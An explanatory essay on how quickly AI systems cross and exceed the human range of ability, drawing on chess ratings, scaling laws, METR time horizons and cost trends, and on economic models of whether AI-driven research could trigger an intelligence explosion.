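The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that mutations explain why people differ in intelligence, but not why that difference should be large compared with the step from a mouse to a person. He tries three other explanations.

People may use their brains inefficiently for tasks such as chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it works extremely slowly. A bad chess player may similarly be using brain circuits that evolved for something else, while a champion has found a way to use more of the brain's power. Driving is harder to explain this way, because it relies on vision and movement, which brains evolved for, yet self-driving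 cars still seemed, when Alexander wrote, to have spent years between the worst and the best human drivers.

Machines may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car had faster reflexes than any driver but coped badly with ice. Its average would fall within the human range even though no single skill did. Alexander found it suspicious that the average would fall there so often. Today's language models make the idea of such uneven skills more convincing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe systems that combine superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make, and such systems don't reach human level on any single date.

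Alexander's last explanation is that humans are so far ahead of other animals that there is room for large differences among humans. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level could then need decades more to pass Einstein's, even if it progressed at a steady rate. He compares humans to whales, which evolved from far smaller land animals and can now differ from one another by more than the weight of an elephant.

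He offers brain size as weak support. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 millilitres, and he thinks the gap between the largest and smallest may be about the same as the gap between the smallest and a chimpanzee's. But chimpanzee brains average 405 millilitres, so the second gap is larger, at 645 millilitres compared with 450. The difference is even greater in proportion, because the largest of the men's brains is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, which is 2.6 times the size of an average chimpanzee's.

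If Alexander's last explanation is right, AI should take longer to cross the human range. But evolution must then have added a lot of intelligence in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the right design exists. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

### Hsu's IQ of 1,000

Stephen Hsu has tried to estimate how much higher human intelligence could go without new genes. He thinks that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a small amount, and that nobody has the better version of every one.

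Coin tosses show how the estimate works. In 10,000 tosses, the average number of heads is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. If each toss stands for a genetic variant and heads for its better version, a person with all heads is 5,000 above the average, or 100 standard deviations. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is an IQ of well over 1,000. No such person has ever lived, because inheriting the better version every time is about as unlikely as tossing 10,000 heads in a row.

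The result depends on how common the worse versions are. Hsu believes most of the variants are harmful and fairly rare, which leaves less room for improvement. If only one person in ten carried each harmful version, the average person would have 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 30. Removing them all would add 33 standard deviations instead of 100. That would still be an IQ of almost 600, though Hsu says it is not at all clear that IQ has any meaning in this range.

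He also assumes that the effects add up. That is roughly true of the differences among living people, but it may fail far outside their range. Hsu treats height as genetically similar to intelligence. A standard deviation of height is about 7 centimetres, so 100 of them would add 7 metres, and no human skeleton could support a person almost 9 metres tall. Slate Star Codex discusses another objection, from the biologist PZ Myers. Ten thousand genes would be about half of all human genes, and many of them must do other jobs in the body, so a variant that improves memory might weaken the heart. This objection is weaker for variants that are plain defects, since repairing them would probably help elsewhere in the body too.

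Hsu's figure is therefore much too uncertain to use as a forecast. But even a tenth of it would put the limit for a human brain ten standard deviations above the mean, far beyond anyone who has ever lived. The most intelligent people so far are probably not close to the biological limit, let alone the limit for machines.

### How long machines took to cross the range

AI systems have passed through the human range at several tasks, so we can see how long each crossing took. AI Impacts has gathered dates for most of the tasks in this table.

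| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any human | About 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur | Victory over a top player | About 40 years (1952–1994) |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any human | More than 30 years (to 2017) |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
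| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% | Above the typical person tested | Less than 8 months (2026) |

Evidence from the older games supports Grace (2015), who reported in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that programs had improved gradually through the human range in chess, Go and backgammon. She acknowledged that general AI might be different. Chess programs gained little strength from each doubling of their hardware, and her very rough calculation suggested that brains gain several times as much from doubling in size.

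Chess programs clearly kept improving at much the same pace after they overtook the best human player. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), their top rating rose by about 43 points a year, from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, when they passed Garry Kasparov's 2,851. It then rose by about 47 points a year, to 3,558 by July 2020. The early ratings are rough, and ratings from games between computers may not match human ones exactly.

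How long Go programs took to cross the human range depends on where one starts counting. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, counts more than 30 years from beginner to champion. Alexander notes that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and that one defeated the champion Lee Sedol six months later. Progress can be slow over the whole range and still be very fast in the last stretch, which is the part people notice.

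ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of general intelligence. It is run by ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded. The player has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out its rules and goal, and reach the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human. A player can earn up to 115% on a level, but the total is capped at 100%. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%.

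That score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for an earlier model, which scored 62.7% on one setup and 99.9% on the other. The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the adapted one also keeps its reasoning between requests. Chollet has said that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people.

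With it, the earlier model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This still doesn't show that it crossed the whole human range, because the best people are better than the median, and a score that stops at 100% can't show how far ahead a machine is. The time was also short partly because the test's designers looked for tasks that people found easy and current machines could not do, then measured the time from then. Researchers had been working towards such abilities for decades, as they had with chess. Machines took longer to do well on an older version, ARC-AGI-2. The best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified scored 37.6% in December 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% eleven months later.

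### Problems that the best humans had not solved

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test than games and puzzles, where AI can be compared with human champions. If a problem has been famous for decades, the best people have tried and failed to solve it. AI systems solved several open problems in 2026, besides the Jacobian conjecture.

In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many practical problems in a reasonable time. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence took three days to prove a conjecture about quantum computers that Aaronson had helped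 to formulate. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was also proved that month with the help of AI.

Mathematical ability can evidently exceed that of the best humans. The machines' proofs are weaker evidence about why the machines succeeded. A system that works day and night on many approaches at once may think better than a mathematician, or it may just think more. Human experts have understood the proof of Aaronson's conjecture, so at least that proof was not beyond human comprehension.

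Pure ability also counts for more in mathematics than in most fields. A proof needs no laboratory, money or permission, and a computer can check it. Chollet denies that the brain alone determines problem-solving ability. If it did, he argues, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. Machines have now solved such problems in mathematics, but they have not taken over the world, and people still decide which problems the machines work on.

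## Do machines gain less and less from more computing power?

By 2026 AI systems could solve mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, but AI companies were also spending far more on computers than a few years earlier. If each gain in ability takes many times as much computing power as the last, returns are diminishing, and a machine can't get far ahead just by adding hardware. Chess programs and language models both seem to follow this pattern.

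### Chess strength

A chess program chooses its move by looking ahead, and the number of positions it has to examine multiplies with every further move. If each position has three continuations worth checking, looking ten moves ahead means examining about 59,000 positions, and looking eleven ahead means about 177,000. Doubling the computing power therefore adds a fixed amount of depth, however deep the program already looks. Playing strength rises in roughly the same way:

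*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + *k* log<sub>2</sub>(*C*)

*R* is the Elo rating, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the rating on one computer, *C* is the number of computers, and *k* is the number of points gained per doubling. Chess programmers often use 50 to 70 as a rule of thumb for *k*.

Suppose *k* is 60. The first extra computer adds 60 points. With 1,024 computers the program has gained 600 points, but the last 60 points took 512 computers. Returns also diminish when measured in odds, because each doubling of the odds (120 points) takes four times as much computing power. With 1,024 computers, the program's odds of beating its one-computer version would be about 32 to one. In practice the gain per doubling also shrinks as programs get stronger, because the best ones draw most of their games against each other.

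### Prediction error in language models

A language model learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its error, or *loss*, is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of 0.

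The loss falls smoothly as developers put more computing power into training, and researchers call the relationship a *scaling law*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*<sup>*α*</sup>

*L* is the loss and *C* is the computing power. *E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* is a constant, and *α* determines how quickly the removable error falls as *C* grows. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a curve of this kind to more than 400 models. Their results imply an *α* of about 0.15 if developers divide the computing power sensibly between a larger model and more text. A later analysis of the same data gives a value nearer 0.18.

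The table shows what happens if *α* is 0.15 and the removable error starts at 1.

| Computing power | Removable error | Error removed per extra unit of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.00016 |

Halving the removable error takes about a hundred times as much computing power, and halving it again takes another hundredfold increase.

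### What a small fall in error can bring

A model's abilities can change a lot when its loss falls only a little. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of several models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

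The loss can change little even when ability improves a lot, because it averages over every token, and most tokens are easy. In a mathematical proof of 10,000 tokens, perhaps only ten depend on the central idea. If a model learned that idea, the probability it gives each of those ten tokens might rise from 1% to 50%, but its average loss on the proof would fall by only 0.004. Pachocki expects that as models approach the error that can't be removed, smaller falls in the loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

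The evidence for a close link between loss and ability is mixed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The models still improved a great deal because OpenAI trained them further after the prediction stage, including to reason before answering. Mowshowitz also doubts that the fall to 0.76 necessarily caused the success in mathematics, since everything else about the models was improving too.

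### Long tasks and small errors

For a job that fails if any step fails, a simple formula relates reliability to length. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* steps is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to a half gives the number of steps that a system completes half the time:

*n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*)

If errors are independent, a machine with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy the number rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

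*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a plan without making a mistake, and gave them the plan and all the facts they needed. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers. On every turn it got some of the words, looked up their numbers and added those numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

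The formula assumes that each step is equally likely to succeed whatever happened before it, and that the system never repairs a mistake. The experiments contradicted the first assumption. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and models made more new mistakes when the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. The second assumption often fails on real tasks, because a system that checks its work can recover from an error and get further than the formula predicts.

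Even where the formula holds, it doesn't turn diminishing returns on computing power into increasing ones. If errors per step fell as slowly as the removable loss in the table above, a machine with ten times the computing power could complete tasks only 1.4 times as long. Task length would grow faster than computing power only if each doubling of computing power cut errors per step by more than half. Loss is not the same as the error rate on a step, so the real figure could be higher or lower than 1.4.

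### How long a task can AI complete?

The research organisation METR measures what AI systems can do in practice. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the AI usually finishes them much faster.

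*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025 and as much as 27 hours by November 2026, the latter on a new and harder set of tasks. Those two figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, so either growth has sped up or the old and new tasks are not quite comparable. In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

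The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and for people who failed at a task. These adjustments never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3.

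GPT-5's results show that real failures are not independent errors. The model had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its errors had been independent, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results, and it would have completed 44-minute tasks 80% of the time. METR's figure for 80% success, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, was only 25 minutes. Models therefore lengthen their horizons partly by learning to do things they could not do at all before.

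Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some early growth in the horizon may have reflected how little difficulty rises over this range rather than a large gain in ability. The latest systems have horizons well beyond this range.

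Doubling the horizon also doesn't double how much work people can hand over. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so a person will need longer to fix each failure. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks AI completes there are far shorter than METR's chart implies. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart implied.

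### Growth over time is not a return on resources

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. We could calculate the return on computing power from this growth only if computing power were all that changed and we knew how much had been added.

The top chess programs improved at a steady rate despite diminishing returns to computing power, but only because that power grew exponentially. If computers doubled in speed every two years and each doubling added 60 rating points, faster hardware accounted for about 30 of the roughly 45 points the programs gained each year. Better software and more expensive machines would account for the rest.

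Time horizons could grow exponentially for the same reason. Suppose a model's time horizon rises with the square root of computing power. If computing power grew a hundredfold every year, the time horizon would grow tenfold every year, although each added computer would contribute less than the one before.

Spending has grown fast. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a leading language model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, and growing fourfold a year. At that rate it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year in three more years, so spending can't keep growing this fast for long.

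The same performance also costs less than it used to. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

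Better chips explain only a small part of this. Roodman and Bye say that the cost of a given score has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing power, which implies that that price fell about 1.5-fold a year. That leaves a yearly factor of about 8.5 for better models, better software and competition between companies (see table).

| Quantity | Approximate growth per year |
|---|---|
| Spending on training a leading model | 3.5-fold |
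| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold |
| Performance per unit of computing power | 8.5-fold |
| All three multiplied together | 45-fold |
| Time horizon | 10-fold |

Spending and chips alone multiply computing power by about five a year. With better software included, the input grew 45-fold while the output grew tenfold, so each doubling of the input made the tasks machines could do only about 1.5 times as long. Leaving out software would make returns appear to increase, because a fivefold input would seem to have produced the tenfold output. Returns diminish as long as better software multiplies the input by more than about two a year.

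The figure of 8.5 is rough and probably too high for this purpose. It comes from the price of running a model, not the cost of training one. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article noted that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in price. The fall also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about threefold a year, on one mathematics test, to a thousandfold. Still, 8.5 would have to be more than four times too high to reverse the conclusion.

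Other evidence also suggests that money and hardware are not the whole explanation. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted only tasks that the AI did for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost, horizons still doubled about every three months. The improvement therefore did not come merely from spending more on each task. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the recent speed-up in the company's progress.

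Some of the growth may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, attributes part of it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning was once a tiny share of spending, so companies could expand it many times over without spending much more in total. The essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a large share. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026.

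### What would count as increasing returns?

A fair test would change the computing power while keeping the training method and the tasks fixed. Returns would be increasing if doubling the computing power more than doubled a result that has natural units, such as the length of task completed or the number of problems solved. The chess and scaling-law results come close to such a test, and they show diminishing returns in odds of winning and in prediction error. METR's time horizons compare systems that differ in more than computing power, so even rapid growth in those horizons can't show increasing returns.

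The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR experiment that also varied the budget directly. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, tried to shorten the time it takes to train a small language model. Human volunteers had already made the process 33 times as fast, at a cost that METR very roughly estimates at $2,500 for each further 1%. The best two AI models gained about 1% and 1.5%. AI was better value on small budgets, but people had overtaken every model by the time budgets reached $3,300. So these models' returns on money diminished more sharply than people's did. Companies have since released stronger models, which may keep improving at higher budgets.

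The best candidates for increasing returns are tasks that a machine can't do at all until it reaches some level of ability. A modest increase in computing power can take the number of successes from zero to many, as may have happened with open problems in mathematics. Pachocki describes solutions appearing one after another once OpenAI moved to the model with a loss of 0.76. But he doesn't say how much computing power that model took, or how much of its advantage came from better methods. To measure the effect of computing power alone, a company could train one design at several sizes and test each version on the same unsolved problems.

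## Can intelligence be used to produce more intelligence?

People can make a machine more able by buying more computers, but a machine that is good at research could also discover better ways to build machines, and each successor could continue the work. Whether progress would then speed up, hold steady or fade out depends on the return on reinvestment, which is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

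### One equation for growth

A single equation covers the main possibilities:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*<sup>*φ*</sup>

*I* is the ability of the best machine, d*I*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises, and *k* sets the overall speed. The exponent *φ* determines how much faster a more capable machine improves. If *φ* is 0, ability doesn't affect the rate, so *I* rises by the same amount each year. If *φ* is 1, a machine twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If *φ* is 2, it improves four times as fast.

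Each doubling of ability takes 2<sup>1−*φ*</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year.

| *φ* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 75 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 1.5 | 0.7 times | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
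| 2 | Half | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

When *φ* is above 1, doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Something would stop the process first, but the equation could still describe growth well over a very large range.

The human population once grew faster than exponentially. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that over the last million years the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. That corresponds to a *φ* of 2. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), describes a 1960 model that extended the curve and reached an infinite population in 2026. Instead growth slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. So faster-than-exponential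 growth can happen, but past growth is a poor guide to how long it will last.

The value of *φ* also depends on the scale used to measure ability. If ability grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so *φ* is 1 for ability and 0 for its logarithm. But Ord shows that changing the scale does not affect whether growth reaches infinity in finite time, as long as neither scale has an upper limit.

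### Two arguments from a logarithm

Some sceptics argue that a machine's improvements would grow only as the logarithm of its ability or of the work it does. The conclusion depends on what the logarithm describes. In Yudkowsky's fizzle case, which he describes without endorsing, reinvestment soon stops. Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton CITP in 2018, concluded that ability would keep growing, at a pace "barely more than linear".

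Suppose a machine starts with 10 units of ability and each unit does one unit of work. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. In Yudkowsky's sequence, the logarithm gives the machine's total gain over its starting ability. Reinvesting that gain raises it from 2.30 to 2.51 and then to 2.527, but it never passes 2.53, so the machine levels off at about 12.5 units. In Felten's version, the logarithm gives the gain from each round, which is added to the earlier gains. The machine goes from 10 units to 12.3, 14.8 and 17.5, and passes 500 within a hundred rounds.

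In Yudkowsky's sequence, a machine does a fixed amount of work once and can then build only on the gains from that work. Felten's machine keeps working year after year, as a research laboratory does. In his equation, d*I*/d*t* is proportional to log(*I*), so *I* grows like *t* log(*t*). This growth never stops, but it is slower than in the equation above for any *φ* greater than 0.

Felten based the logarithm on chess, where the ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while their computing power and the quality of their algorithms grew exponentially. He thought designing machines might be similar, though he said nobody could be sure. Ord objects that chess programs improved exponentially if measured by their odds of winning instead of their ratings. The choice of measure affects Felten's conclusion. If each point of ability doubled the work a machine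 could do, the logarithm of the work would be proportional to ability, and the same rule would give a *φ* of 1.

Growth can also be linear because the problem gets harder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the speed of improvement as the effort put into it divided by *recalcitrance*, the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) points out that recalcitrance may also rise in proportion to intelligence. Effort and recalcitrance then nearly cancel, and growth approaches a straight line.

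### Chalmers's thesis and Thorstad's objections

Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to a *φ* of 1 if every generation of machines takes equally long to build. If each machine can design a successor 10% better than itself, ability is 2.6 times its starting level after ten generations and 117 times after fifty. Chalmers thinks a 10% improvement in one generation would probably lead to an improvement of more than 10% in the next. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important, even though their abilities differed relatively little.

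Thorstad replies that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so we can't use it to tell whether the thesis would hold through many rounds of improvement. He adds that intelligence is not the same as skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both replies are sound, so we can't infer the value of *φ* from Turing's example.

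Thorstad also gives general reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. He is arguing against the claim that machines will quickly come to exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, and he is right that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. A weaker claim, such as that ten years of progress will happen in one, needs less evidence.

One of his reasons is that a single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time were eliminated and the rest could not be reduced, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast. But a capable researcher would turn to the remaining tenth next, and might find a way around it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a model in which explosive growth is possible despite such bottlenecks if the automation of both software and hardware research advances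 quickly enough. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Thorstad also argues from physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits will slow the growth of hardware. They matter less for software, which a machine can improve without new chips, though software must reach a limit too.

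Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites a 2022 survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. This is good evidence of diminishing returns on resources, although some of the linear gains, including those in chess, would be exponential if measured in other units. Thorstad is still right to ask anyone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence to say what that would consist of.

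### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one in the 2000s.

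The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the same decline in the productivity of computer chip research in a 2020 study, which Thorstad cites. Productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so companies had to do about 18 times as much research to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

François Chollet made a stronger claim in his 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, that science advances linearly even though the resources put into it grow exponentially. Bloom and colleagues agree that each advance takes more effort than the last, but the chips they studied improved exponentially. The two descriptions are compatible if a unit of scientific progress is like a doubling, because chips doubled once every two years, which is linear progress when counted in doublings. If so, Chollet's linear progress would not rule out exponential growth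 in what people can do with science.

The chip figures also give a rough estimate of how quickly ideas got harder to find. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. The transistor count therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research, and each of those five doublings needed about 14% more research than the one before.

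If computers did all of this research, doubling their speed would double the research. Ord describes a simple model of this by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. However many doublings follow, the total time never exceeds four years. If each doubling also needs 14% more research than the last, that limit rises only to about 4.7 years. In reality, chip factories take years to build, and faster chips did not replace the people who designed them. But an explosion is possible even when research productivity falls, if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

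Thorstad replies that even a small rise in difficulty becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds, and that machines would face it as much as people do. Both points are true, but a workforce of machines would compound too. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match top researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least two million such researchers. We therefore have to compare how fast the difficulty grows with how fast the machine workforce grows.

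### Models of AI research

Economists measure the returns to research effort with a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If its efficiency doubles, twice as many AI researchers can run at once. If *r* is 1.5, that doubling of effort leads to another one and a half doublings of efficiency, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 1, the pace of progress stays steady, and if *r* is below 1, it slows down.

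The equation that Chan and colleagues use shows how this relates to *φ*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>*E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

*A* is software efficiency and *E* is research effort. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent *λ* describes how much extra researchers add, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way. When AI does all the research, *E* is proportional to *A*. Growth then depends on *A* to the power 1 + *λ* − *β*, which takes the place of *φ*. This exponent is above 1 when *λ* is greater than *β*, which is the same as saying that *r*, or *λ* divided by *β*, is above 1.

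The estimates of *r* allow for an explosion but are uncertain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho the most detailed up to then. It reports that the returns may be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive. Chan and colleagues rely on a later study by Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so *r* could well be below 1 in two of the three areas.

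Averaging across the areas gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a present doubling time of about 4.5 months and find that progress would be ten times as fast after roughly 17 months. The value of *λ* is odd because it means that twice as many researchers achieve more than twice as much, whereas economists usually assume that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the speed-up would take about 23 months. The result depends much more on whether *r* is above 1 than on whether *λ* is 1.40 or 1.

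The true value of *r* could be lower than estimated because computing power grew rapidly during the years that the estimates cover. Some methods work much better on large computers, so part of the apparent progress in software may have come from hardware. But *r* could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill's count of researchers is only a rough proxy, since it is the number of people who had published papers in each area. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold at many times that rate.

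Efficiency also differs from ability, since a million mediocre researchers may not be able to do what one brilliant researcher can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two separately. In its model, better technology gives a company more AI research per unit of computing power and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters because slow tasks delay the others, as they do in Jones's model of research.

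All of these estimates of *r* describe what would happen once AI does the research without people. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam judges from the best data available in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. In a 2026 note for METR, two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* consider several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, and find none of them overwhelming. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

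### Do experiments hold research back?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If every good idea needs a large experiment, a million extra researchers would mostly wait for computing time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether researchers and computing power can replace each other. It uses 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to staff.

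When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This suggests that employees and computing power are good substitutes, which would make an explosion possible. But the largest models also grew, so experiments at nearly full scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the companies' response to prices was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this measure, each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, and extra researchers without extra computers achieve nothing. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

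The second result is weakly supported. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. That amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

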